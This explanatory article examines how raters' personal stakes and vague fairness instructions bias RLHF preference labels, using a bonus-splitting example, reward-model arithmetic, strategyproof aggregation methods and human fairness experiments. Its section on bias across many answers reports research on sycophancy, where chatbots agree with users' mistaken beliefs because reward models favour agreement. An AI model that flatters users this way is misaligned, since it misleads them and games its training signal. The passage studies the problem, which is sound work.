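# Self-serving bias in human preference labels under vague fairness criteria

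## Preference labels, fairness criteria and the rater's own stake

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots partly on human judgments. A rater (also called an "annotator" or "labeler") reads two outputs that a system produced for the same request and records which one is better. This record is called a preference label. Sometimes the rater has to judge by a moral standard such as fairness, and the instructions leave its meaning open. The rater may then settle on the meaning that favours their own side and sincerely believe it is the right one. Psychologists and economists call this self-serving bias. A biased label looks like any other label in the dataset, and the AI system learns from it in the same way.

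### From a label to an AI system

The standard method for using such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output on how well it meets the criterion. Finally, the developer adjusts the AI system to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the system directly on the labels, but they depend on the same human judgments.

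*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents an early case in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, using a formula that converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI collected only one person's judgment on most comparisons. Those comparisons had no other judgments to combine, so the training data reflected a single rater's understanding of the criterion.

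The labelling business has grown. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that companies now buy labels from specialist vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches after both sides agree on long written instructions. Raters often use a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to a win or loss before training. A rater who finds two answers almost equally fair then produces the same label as one who is certain, so a slight preference for the rater's own side can count as much as a strong one. AI models now supply some of the preference data too. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

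### Rival readings of "fairer"

Suppose a manager asks an assistant how to split a $1,200 bonus between two workers. Worker A worked 60 hours and finished 20 units, while Worker B worked 40 hours and finished 30. The assistant drafts several proposals, and a rater sees two at a time, with instructions to choose the fairer one.

| Reading of "fair" | A receives | B receives | Who gains over equal shares |
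|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $600 | $600 | neither |
| Shares by hours worked | $720 | $480 | A |
| Shares by output | $480 | $720 | B |
| Shares by need | depends on facts not given | depends on facts not given | the needier worker |

If the $1,200 is divided by hours worked, A gets $720, having worked 60 of the 100 hours. If it is divided by units finished, A gets $480, having finished 20 of the 50 units. The word "fairer" doesn't determine which division to use.

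Philosophers have defended each of the readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes strict equality, which rests on the equal moral standing of persons, alongside principles that reward people for their work and principles based on welfare. Even strict equality is a family of principles, because its defenders must say what should be equal and over what period. Equal bonuses this month, for example, may leave the workers' pay for the year unequal. Need is another basis for dividing the money, and Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, asks whether the person in greatest need should have priority or whether everyone should receive something in proportion to need. To apply either version to the bonus, a rater would need to know more about the two workers than the prompt reveals.

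The first three rows of the table match a set of formulas that Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), tested in Norway. They gave 96 first-year business students 300 kroner each (about $50) and assigned each student by lot a low or high rate of return, which doubled or quadrupled whatever the student invested. Students chose how much to invest, and then each member of a pair proposed a division of the pair's joint income. Write *X* for the joint income, *q*₁ and *q*₂ for the two investments and *a*₁ for the first person's rate of return. The first person's fair share is then:

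- *X*/2 for a strict egalitarian;
- *X* · *q*₁/(*q*₁ + *q*₂) for a liberal egalitarian, who holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck;
- *a*₁*q*₁, that is, whatever the person produced, for a libertarian.

Put hours in place of investment, treat units per hour as the rate of return, and value each unit at $24, so that the 50 units are worth the $1,200 bonus. The formulas then give A $600, $720 and $480. (The match for hours holds only if the workers chose their hours. If B leaves early to care for a parent, a liberal egalitarian has reason to drop hours as the measure.)

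Using a statistical model of the students' offers, Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% held the strict egalitarian ideal, 38.1% the liberal egalitarian one and 18.4% the libertarian one. They could not tell which ideal each student held, as most students offered less than any of the three required. Still, even this small, homogeneous group evidently disagreed about what was fair. Views vary more across countries. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) found that the view that merit justifies inequality was most common in the West, and that egalitarian and libertarian views had substantial support in many countries. A company that recruits raters in several countries and asks them for the "fairer" split should expect them to disagree, even if they have nothing to gain.

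### What else could explain the label

Take a rater who works long hours herself and who picks the 720/480 split. At least four explanations fit her label.

The rater's choice of 720/480 has several possible explanations. She may sincerely believe that effort deserves pay and would say the same if she were the fast worker with the short week, which makes this ordinary disagreement with people who favour another reading of fairness. She may believe it just as sincerely but only because it suits her, and would have thought output the obvious measure if she had been the fast worker, which is self-serving bias. She may privately think equal shares are fairer but choose 720/480 to push the system towards people like herself, which is strategic misreporting. Or she may have been tired and clicked on the left-hand answer.

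Researchers can check for many kinds of rater error by comparing the label with the truth. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error in human judgments of AI outputs, and it assumes that someone could in principle know the quality of those outputs. The bonus has no agreed right answer to check against. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between label noise, where raters make mistakes, and cases in which more than one output is valid. For fairness, then, the evidence of bias has to come from how a rater's judgment changes with their stake in the outcome.

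Carelessness is the least troublesome of the four for a developer with plenty of data, because random slips in both directions tend to cancel out. But if a condition such as stress persistently pushes raters' judgments one way, its effect can survive averaging over any number of labels, even when the raters work independently, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no data yet, but the statistical point applies equally to a stake that many raters share. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) warns that all the raters of an item can agree and still be mistaken. If every rater in the pool works long hours, the developer can learn very little from near-unanimity for 720/480.

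*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) takes the idea of strategic misreporting from voting, where a person casts a vote that differs from their true preference to get a better result. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model this mathematically. Each rater has a true reward function, which describes what they want from the system, but may supply labels that follow a different one. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by doing so. They prove that in the worst case a single strategic rater can ruin the result of an existing method. They also prove that preventing this can reduce performance, since with *k* raters any fully strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best possible system. The work contains no data on real raters, and it doesn't address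 self-serving bias, because a biased rater already reports what she believes and so has no reason to change her label when a method rewards honesty.

### The role swap

Researchers can distinguish self-serving bias from honest disagreement by presenting the same case again with the rater's role switched. A rater who was first A, with 60 hours and 20 units, is now B, with 40 hours and 30 units. If she believes in pay by hours, she still splits the money by hours and awards herself $480. If her stake determines her judgment, she now finds pay by output fairer and awards herself $720, the same amount she awarded herself as A.

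The test has to change the rater's own position, because swapping the letters in the text would not be enough. A rater who works long hours in her real job gains from the hours principle whichever worker is labelled A, so she could pass a letter-swap test while strongly favouring her own interest. An experimenter can switch raters' roles in a laboratory but can hardly switch their careers.

Asking the same person to judge from both roles can understate the bias, because someone who has just defended pay by hours may stick to it for consistency. The usual solution is to assign each person one role at random and compare the two groups, since random assignment spreads sincere believers in each principle about evenly between them. Suppose 70 of 100 people in A's role call the split by hours fairer, but only 45 of 100 in B's role do. The difference of 25 percentage points measures the effect of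 the role, although it doesn't show which individuals were affected.

A role swap cannot distinguish bias from misreporting, because a rater who lies for gain also changes sides. One way to check sincerity separately is to pay raters for correctly predicting what an uninvolved judge would call fair. A rater who knows her label is false can still predict correctly and collect the money, whereas one who has persuaded herself will tend to err in her own favour. Carelessness is easier to detect, because a careless rater often contradicts herself when shown the same pair twice with nothing changed.

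Selfish behaviour does not establish self-serving bias. In the Norwegian experiment, 75 of the 96 students offered their partner less than any of the three fairness ideals called for, but they may have known what was fair and wanted the money more. Cappelen and colleagues note that asking people with no stake avoids self-serving bias. However, they think these people's answers are very sensitive to how the question is framed, because they never have to act on the ideal they endorse.

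### What raters have at stake

A stake is anything that the rater, or a group the rater belongs to, gains or loses by the judgment. The plainest kind is money that depends on which output wins, but paid raters usually earn the same whichever answer they choose. They do have an interest in keeping the work. OpenAI selected its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a test task, and Ouyang and colleagues count the paid job and the people who gave the instructions among the influences on the labels. Wanting to keep the work inclines raters towards the reading of fairness they presume the client holds, which may not be the one that favours them.

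A rater can also be a future user of the system. The InstructGPT contractors had not written the customers' prompts and could not see the context in which a customer would use the answer. ChatGPT, by contrast, asks its own users to choose between two answers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which presumes that the choices help train a later reward model. Lambert is more cautious, saying that such choices may train future models or only compare existing ones, depending on the application. If worker A asks a chatbot how her boss ought to split the bonus and then picks the better of two replies, she is both a party to the dispute and the rater of the replies. Of the ordinary ways to collect labels, this one probably comes closest to giving the rater a full personal stake.

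Every rater, paid or not, has a group membership, an occupation and a political side. Most requests, such as those for a recipe or a piece of code, involve none of these. A request about hiring preferences, rent control or the pay of contract workers may involve all three, and many raters are contract workers themselves. These stakes are small because one label among thousands changes little for the rater's group, and loyalty may matter more than any expected gain. They may therefore influence judgments less than cash does. They matter mainly because a whole pool of raters can share them. In a pool with equal numbers of long-hours and high-output workers, self-interest would pull labels about the bonus in both directions. The InstructGPT contractors, by contrast, were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors'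 identity, beliefs and background may have affected their value judgments.

Raters with a stake in a question can bring knowledge as well as bias. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text especially affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group. Coyne's analysis helps to show when that makes sense. If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment to new cases, or to supply evidence about some fact, favouring their own interests is an error. If they are meant to represent the public, with some authority to settle the question, their interests are arguably part of what they represent, and the concern is a pool that represents only one side. Developers seldom state which role they intend. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. An instruction to choose the "fairer" answer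 blurs that distinction, because raters have to use some of their own values to follow it.

### What a direct test would need

A direct demonstration would combine a stake, a vague fairness criterion and preference labels on model outputs. An experimenter could randomly assign raters to A's or B's position, have them compare pairs of the assistant's proposals, and pay them according to the split that the trained assistant later recommends. Half the raters would be told to choose the fairer answer, and the other half to choose the answer that follows hours worked. If vagueness allows the bias, labels from A's and B's raters should differ widely under the fairness instruction and only slightly under the hours-worked instruction. The experiment would still need a sincerity check to rule out raters who label against their own beliefs for the money.

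No published study appears to combine real stakes for the rater, a vague fairness criterion and pairwise comparison of an algorithm's outputs. Experiments on bargaining and division have real stakes and leave fairness open to interpretation, but the participants judge claims between people. In other experiments, people's choices train an algorithm, or people rate an algorithm whose decisions affect them, but they don't compare pairs of outputs under a vague criterion. Real preference datasets contain such comparisons but seldom include information about what the raters stood to gain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that even an anonymous rater number, which would link each person's labels, is not reliably available.

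## How a self-serving reading passes from label to reward model

A small model can illustrate how a rater's stake might influence a label and how training on that label would then affect the reward model. It uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and no study has measured them.

### How a stake selects a reading

A rater faces a vague criterion that allows several readings. Suppose she settles on the reading *k* with the highest value of

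*s* · π(*k*) − *c* · *d*(*k*)

where

- π(*k*) is what her side gains if reading *k* prevails, in dollars compared with equal shares;
- *s* is the weight she gives to that gain;
- *d*(*k*) is the distance between *k* and the reading she would endorse if she had no stake, so that reading itself has distance 0;
- *c* is the cost of stretching the criterion by one unit of distance, which includes the effort of finding a plausible argument and the discomfort of half-doubting it.

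Suppose a rater is on worker A's side in the dispute over the $1,200 bonus. Dividing by hours gives A $120 more than equal shares would, and dividing by output gives A $120 less. Suppose also that she would have endorsed the output split if she had no stake, that the hours split lies at distance 1 from it, and that *s* is 0.5. If the instruction is to choose the "fairer" answer, the penalty for stretching it is low, say *c* = 100. The hours split then scores 0.5 × 120 − 100 = −40 and the output split scores 0.5 × (−120) = −60, so she chooses hours. An instruction to reward finished units makes the same stretch much harder to defend. If it raises *c* to 300, the hours split drops to −240, below the output split's −60, and she chooses output.

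With these distances, she switches to her own side's reading whenever *c* is below 240*s*. Her motive is equally strong under both instructions, but it is easier to act on under the vague one.

Economists have used similar models for decades. Konow's *Fair Shares* starts from the observation that people on both sides of a dispute, such as the one over affirmative action, appeal to fairness. In his model, a person who wants more than they think is fair can take it and put up with cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs), take less, or change their mind about what is fair.

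The formula also applies to a rater who misreports on purpose. In that case, *c* stands for the risk of getting caught and any dislike of lying, rather than a sincere rater's difficulty in persuading herself of the self-serving reading.

### From labels to a reward gap

Suppose each rater judges many cases like the bonus. With no stake, they would favour the hours split in half of the cases and the output split in the other half. Now suppose every rater has a stake, and it reverses three in five of the judgments that would have gone against their own side. Each rater then picks their own side's split 80% of the time, because they would have favoured it anyway in 50% of cases and the stake reverses their judgment in another 30%.

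If 70% of the raters gain from the hours split, it wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the labels.

The reward model turns this percentage into scores. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ₕ − *r*ₒ)))

Here *P* is the probability that the hours split wins, *r*ₕ and *r*ₒ are the scores of the hours and output splits, and exp(*x*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Solving for the difference gives

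*r*ₕ − *r*ₒ = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *P* = 0.62, the gap is ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49. Without stakes the same raters would have divided evenly and the gap would have been zero.

More labels would only make the developer's estimate more precise. With 1,000 independent labels, the estimate would usually fall within 0.13 of 0.49, and with 100,000, within about 0.013.

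### When opposite stakes cancel

In an evenly divided pool, the hours split wins 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of the labels. There is no gap, although every rater is biased. If everyone gains from the hours split, it wins 80% and the gap is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Write *g* for the share of the pool that gains from hours and *b* for how often a rater picks their own side's split. The hours split then wins

*P* = ½ + 2(*g* − ½)(*b* − ½)

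of the labels. The tilt is a product, so it disappears if the pool is balanced or if the raters are unbiased, and a developer who cannot change the raters' judgment may still be able to change the pool.

A balanced pool also distorts the reward when uninvolved opinion leans one way. Suppose 60% of judgments would favour the hours split if nobody had a stake. If labellers on each side reverse three in five of the judgments that go against their own interest, the hours split still wins, but with only 54% of the labels, and the reward gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16.

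The developer therefore can't tell from the percentage alone what produced it. A pool in which 70% gain from hours, and nobody would lean either way if uninvolved, yields 62%. A balanced pool whose members would favour hours 80% of the time if uninvolved also yields 62%, as does a pool with no stakes in which 62% of judgments sincerely favour hours. The developer trains the same reward model in all three cases.

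Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a general version of this point. When a developer pools labels without regard to who gave them, the labels influence the trained system's effect only through the share that each answer wins on each request. On average, that effect is the same as if the system handled each request by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, and that the system later meets the same mix of requests as the raters did. Under these assumptions, recruitment determines how much each side counts. A developer who hires seven long-hours workers for every three high-output ones has set the weights, probably without thinking of it as a decision about fairness.

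### What training does to the gap

A reward gap of 0.49 is modest, but the next step of training can turn it into a near-certainty. While the system learns to earn high scores, developers penalise it for moving away from the starting model, since it might otherwise drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by a number β. The system that does best on this combined objective produces each answer *y* with probability

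*q*(*y*) ∝ *q*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where *q*₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, *r*(*y*) is its score, and ∝ means "in proportion to". A small β means a light penalty, so differences in score count for more.

With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of recommending the hours split over the output split by exp(gap/β). For a gap of 0.49 and β = 0.1, this factor is exp(4.9), or about 134. The table applies the formula to different pools, starting from a model that recommends each split equally often.

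| Raters who gain from hours | Labels won by the hours split | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by (β = 0.1) | Answers recommending hours after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 55% | 53% | 0.12 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 70% | 62% | 0.49 | 134 | 99.3% |
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 | about 1 million | 99.9999% |

The second row may be the most worrying, because few developers would notice that a pool leans 55 to 45 or regard 53% of labels as a strong preference.

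The last row reproduces an example from Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They prove that this kind of training raises each answer's share of the labels to the power 1/β, and report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even the gap of 0.49 would multiply the odds by more than a billion billion. The system in Wojtowicz and colleagues' result recommends the hours split 62% of the time because it uses the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, which is equivalent to setting β at 1. The increase from 62% to 99% comes from training the system to seek high scores under a light penalty.

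This sharpening can be useful. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels on chatbot answers, where raters disagree about 37% of the time. Much of that disagreement is probably random error, and pushing the system towards the majority answer removes it, as a majority vote would. But the formula also pushes the system towards the majority answer when that majority comes from a stake the raters share.

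Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty in two, so that a developer can control the variety of answers separately from closeness to the starting model. At one setting, the system gives each answer in proportion to its share of the labels, adjusted for how likely the starting model was to give it. In the example, that would bring the hours split back to 62%, but not to 50%, because the extra 12 points are already in the labels. In practice, they found that the method worked best between the standard setting and full proportionality, because quality began to fall when variety was high.

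The result also depends on the starting model, *Q*₀ in the formula. A model that at first recommended the hours split one time in ten would do so about 94% of the time after a 134-fold increase in the odds, but a model that never recommended it would still never do so. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the starting model gives an answer with probability 0 or 1, so the raters' preferences make no difference. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of the same family does not remove the distortion.

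### Bias across many answers

A chatbot can answer the manager in thousands of ways, so the two-answer calculation is a simplification. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat the general case. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but their main theorem covers any feature that some answers have and others lack, such as dividing a bonus by hours. Take the starting model's own answers to a request and weight each by exp(*r*/β). Training makes the feature more common exactly when answers that have it carry more weight on average than answers that lack it. (They use β for the inverse of the penalty, so 0.1 in the bonus example corresponds to 10 in their notation.)

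If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the effect of light training on how often answers with a feature appear depends on the average of ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) over pairs in which only one answer has the feature, where *P* is the probability that a rater prefers that answer. This average can be negative even when answers with the feature win most of the labels. Suppose answers that divide by hours win 60% of the labels in nine pairs and only 1% in a tenth, perhaps because the tenth answer justifies the split by insulting the faster worker. They win 54% of the labels overall, but the average is about −0.09, so light training makes such answers slightly rarer. A shared stake could therefore fail to tilt the system if raters on both sides strongly reject some of the answers it favours. Under heavy training, a handful of answers with very high scores can decide the direction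 instead.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the theory on existing reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. Which kind of answer the reward favours therefore predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls, at least for factual questions and this form of selection. They didn't examine whether the raters' interests had caused the reward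 models to favour agreement.

They conjecture that a rater may favour an agreeing answer out of politeness to the user, or because the rater holds the same belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, and hiring separate raters should weaken it. Nobody appears to have tested this. The prediction applies to worker A when she rates the replies to her own question about the bonus, since the same interest shapes both her request and her label. Separate raters would help less if they were all long-hours workers too.

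The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of answers that agree with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough that training leaves such answers no more common than before. Applied to the bonus, it would take 0.49 off the score of the hours split and restore the starting model's odds. A developer can identify a false belief by checking the facts, but would have to decide that the preference for hours is a bias before penalising it, and the same subtraction would also erase a sincere majority of 62%.

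All these results assume that the reward model has unlimited data and that training reaches its optimum. Shapira and colleagues note that real systems fall short of both, which could change the size of the effect. The figure of 134 is best read as the pressure a small tilt can exert on training, and a real system might move much less.

### Whether accuracy checks would catch it

Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that raters preferred in held-out pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well this measure detects bad labels. He trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, after swapping the preferred answer in a random subset of them. He then evaluated all the models on 8,552 pairs with their original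 labels.

With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few quality checks would flag, but the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently. Wu also measured the reward margin, the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers. The margin halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

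When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model changed its ranking on 40% of the test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins changed 23%. Self-serving bias is probably more like the small-margin condition, because in the reading-choice model a stake reverses a judgment most easily when the rival reading is close. The comparison is loose, however, since a pair can also have a small margin because both answers are equally dull.

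Wu's result is too optimistic for self-serving bias, because he could test the damaged models against untouched labels. A developer whose raters share a stake would take the test labels from the same raters. In the bonus example, a biased reward model that always prefers the hours split agrees with 62% of those labels, which is the highest score possible for a model that sees only the two answers.

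The problem is even harder to detect in a large dataset. If questions about fair division make up 1% of the test pairs, a reward model that gets every one of them wrong loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy. A developer would have to test those questions separately, using labels from people with no stake or with opposite stakes.

A developer could not rely on the raters' explanations either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and wrote reasons for some of their choices. On four of the trials, the page that asked for reasons showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to object 91% of the time, and some gave specific reasons for preferring that answer. The participants had no stake in the choices, and the texts were unfamiliar to them. But if people can defend a choice they never made,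 a rater's good argument for pay by hours is weak evidence that the argument, rather than self-interest, led to the choice.

### Whether remedies for lying work on sincere raters

Most of the theory on self-interested raters concerns deliberate misreporting. A rater can gain from a false label when the system has more than two answers to choose from. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review work showing that training on preference labels implicitly applies a voting rule called the Borda count, which in effect ranks options by how many pairwise comparisons they win. Suppose 100 raters compare every pair among the hours split, equal shares and the output split:

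- 45 rank hours first, equal shares second and output last;
- 30 rank equal shares first, hours second and output last;
- 25 rank output first, equal shares second and hours last.

An equal split wins 130 comparisons, a split by hours wins 120 and a split by output wins 50, so the equal split ranks first. If the 45 labelers falsely label the output split as fairer than the equal split, the equal split drops to 85 wins and the output split rises to 95, which puts the hours split first with its original 120.

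Kleine Buening and colleagues look for strategyproof methods, under which such lies bring a rater no expected gain, whatever the other raters report. They measure the gain by the rater's own true reward function. Their proof that strategyproofness leads to worse results for the group draws on a classic voting theorem: a rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either can serve the group badly.

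They reduce the cost by accepting a method that is only approximately strategyproof and by assuming that a system can adjust each relevant feature of its answers independently. The method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works in four steps:

1. It estimates a separate reward function for each rater from that rater's labels alone.
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate.
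3. For each feature of the answers, it takes the median of the raters' weights instead of the average.
4. It picks the system that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins allow.

The median discourages exaggeration because a rater who already gives hours more weight than the median rater can overstate her view tenfold without moving the median. The most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of labels each rater supplies, provided those labels cover the range of systems that could result. The loss in quality also shrinks as raters and labels increase, but part of it grows with the number of raters, so a developer who recruits more people needs many more labels from each. The method also requires knowing who gave each label.

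In the 70/30 pool of sincere raters, each long-hours rater chooses the hours split 80% of the time, so her labels imply a reward gap of 1.39 in its favour. Each high-output rater's labels imply the same gap in the opposite direction. Most raters are long-hours workers, so the median gap is 1.39, compared with 0.49 when the developer pools the labels. Taking the median, which is designed to stop raters from pulling the system towards themselves, would therefore nearly triple the tilt. In this one-feature example, even a 51% majority would produce a median gap of 1.39.

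The definition permits this because a sincere rater's true reward function already contains her bias. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) likewise defines truthful feedback by the worker's own private preference, and rewards it with more influence or more pay over time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary pooled training becomes strategyproof when the system chooses between two answers at a time and every rater labels without random errors. Under those conditions, a false label only moves the result away from what the rater wants. Such a system would still favour whichever side supplied more raters.

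Payment schemes have a similar problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes ways to elicit honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check them against. Some schemes pay a rater for matching another rater's answer. In the 70/30 pool, a label for hours matches a randomly chosen colleague's 62% of the time and a label for output 38%, so a high-output worker earns more by labelling for hours against her own view. Bayesian truth serum avoids simple conformity by favouring answers that are more common than raters predicted, but it is also designed to reveal what people believe, whatever led them to believe it.

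A payment that changed the gain might influence sincere raters. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss that their report imposes on everyone else. A rater who had to pay for shifting the bonus towards her own side would gain less from the hours reading, so π would fall and she would have less reason to persuade herself of that reading. This would work only if people's sense of fairness responds to the charge as readily as to the original gain, and the theory assumes that participants know their own preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment schemes often impractical. Raising *c* by naming the standard in the instructions needs no payments, and it affects both liars and sincere raters.

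## Experiments on self-serving fairness judgments between people

The bonus calculations assumed that a stake in the outcome reverses three in five of the judgments that would have gone against a rater's own side. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have measured how far a stake shifts people's idea of a fair share. Their participants, mostly students, divided money, negotiated wages or argued over a lawsuit. None of them rated an AI system's output, and most named a fair amount instead of choosing between two options.

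### Fair pay for oneself and for another

In 1979 the psychologists Messick and Sentis gave participants a problem much like the bonus dispute. One person has worked 7 hours at a task and received $25, another has worked 10 hours, and the participant says what the second person should get. On average, participants who imagined that they had worked the 10 hours thought they should get $35.24, while those who imagined that they had worked the 7 hours thought the other person should get $30.29. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes this as the first study designed to detect an egocentric bias in judgments of fairness.

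"Fair" could mean equal pay, which would give the ten-hour worker $25, or the same hourly rate, which would give $35.71. When people judged their own ten hours, their average was within 50 cents of $35.71. When they judged someone else's ten hours, the average was almost exactly halfway between the two amounts. That could mean that half of them chose equal pay and half chose the same hourly rate, or that everyone compromised.

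The questionnaire was hypothetical, but Thompson and Loewenstein also describe a 1974 experiment in which Van Avermaet used real money. Each participant worked on a questionnaire for 45 or 90 minutes, completed 3 or 6 sections of it, and learned how long another person had worked and how much they had finished. The participant then received $7 in change and an envelope addressed to the other person, and was told to keep their own share and send the rest.

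Participants who had worked twice as long and finished twice as much kept $4.68, almost exactly the proportional share of $4.67. Those who had worked half as long and finished half as much kept $3.33, which was close to an equal split and more than their proportional share of $2.33. Each group came close to the principle that favored it. But Van Avermaet had not told anyone to take a *fair* share, so some participants may simply have taken what they wanted, as Thompson and Loewenstein point out.

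### Bargaining over wages

Thompson and Loewenstein wanted to know whether such differences lead to costly disputes. In their first experiment, 42 business students negotiated in pairs, with one student representing a union and the other the management of a small steel firm. Both read the same five-page case. Before negotiating, each wrote down a fair wage "from the vantage point of a neutral third party" without showing it to the other. Each student's course grade depended on how the wage they negotiated compared with those negotiated by others in the same role, and the students knew that their answers about fairness would not affect their grades.

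On average, the union side judged $10.61 an hour to be a fair wage, and management judged $10.46 to be fair. Under the rules of the exercise, that 15-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. Pairs who disagreed more about the fair wage also had longer strikes. Each extra ten cents of disagreement was associated with about 1.4 more strike days, although disagreement accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in strike length. A strike of average length, 7.4 days, cost the union about $644,000, which was more than the 15 cents was worth to it.

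The second experiment had 180 participants, who negotiated teachers' salaries between $24,000 and $26,000 as representatives of a teachers' union or a school board. Half of the pairs stated a fair salary before negotiating and half afterwards. Before negotiation, union representatives put the fair salary at $25,250 on average and board representatives at $24,895, a gap of $355. Among pairs who answered afterwards, the gap was $170. Bargaining seems to have narrowed the disagreement, or the settlement may have come to seem fair to both sides.

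This experiment also tested whether selective memory could help explain the bias. After the negotiation, participants who had read background facts about the dispute listed all they could remember. On average, they recalled 4.18 facts that favoured their own side and 3.52 that favoured the other. Those whose recall most favoured their own side tended to have the most self-serving view of a fair salary, although the link on the teachers' side could have been due to chance. Participants rated the facts they recalled for each side as about equally important.

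### The motorcycle case

The best-known experiments use a lawsuit from Texas. A motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after an accident, and two participants, one on each side, try to settle. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, sets out the procedure:

1. Both participants read the same 27 pages of testimony and know that they have identical information.
2. Each writes down what a neutral third party would call a fair settlement, and guesses what a real judge awarded after reading the same material. A guess within $5,000 of the award earns a $1 bonus.
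3. They negotiate for up to 30 minutes. The defendant starts with $10, and each $10,000 in the case is worth $1 in cash.
4. Every five minutes without agreement costs each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agree, the judge's award applies, which was $30,560.

Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and Babcock (1993) ran the first version of the experiment with undergraduates and law students from two universities. Plaintiffs predicted a higher award than defendants did and also considered a higher settlement fair. The pairs with the widest differences were the least likely to settle. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as defendants' across this series of experiments.

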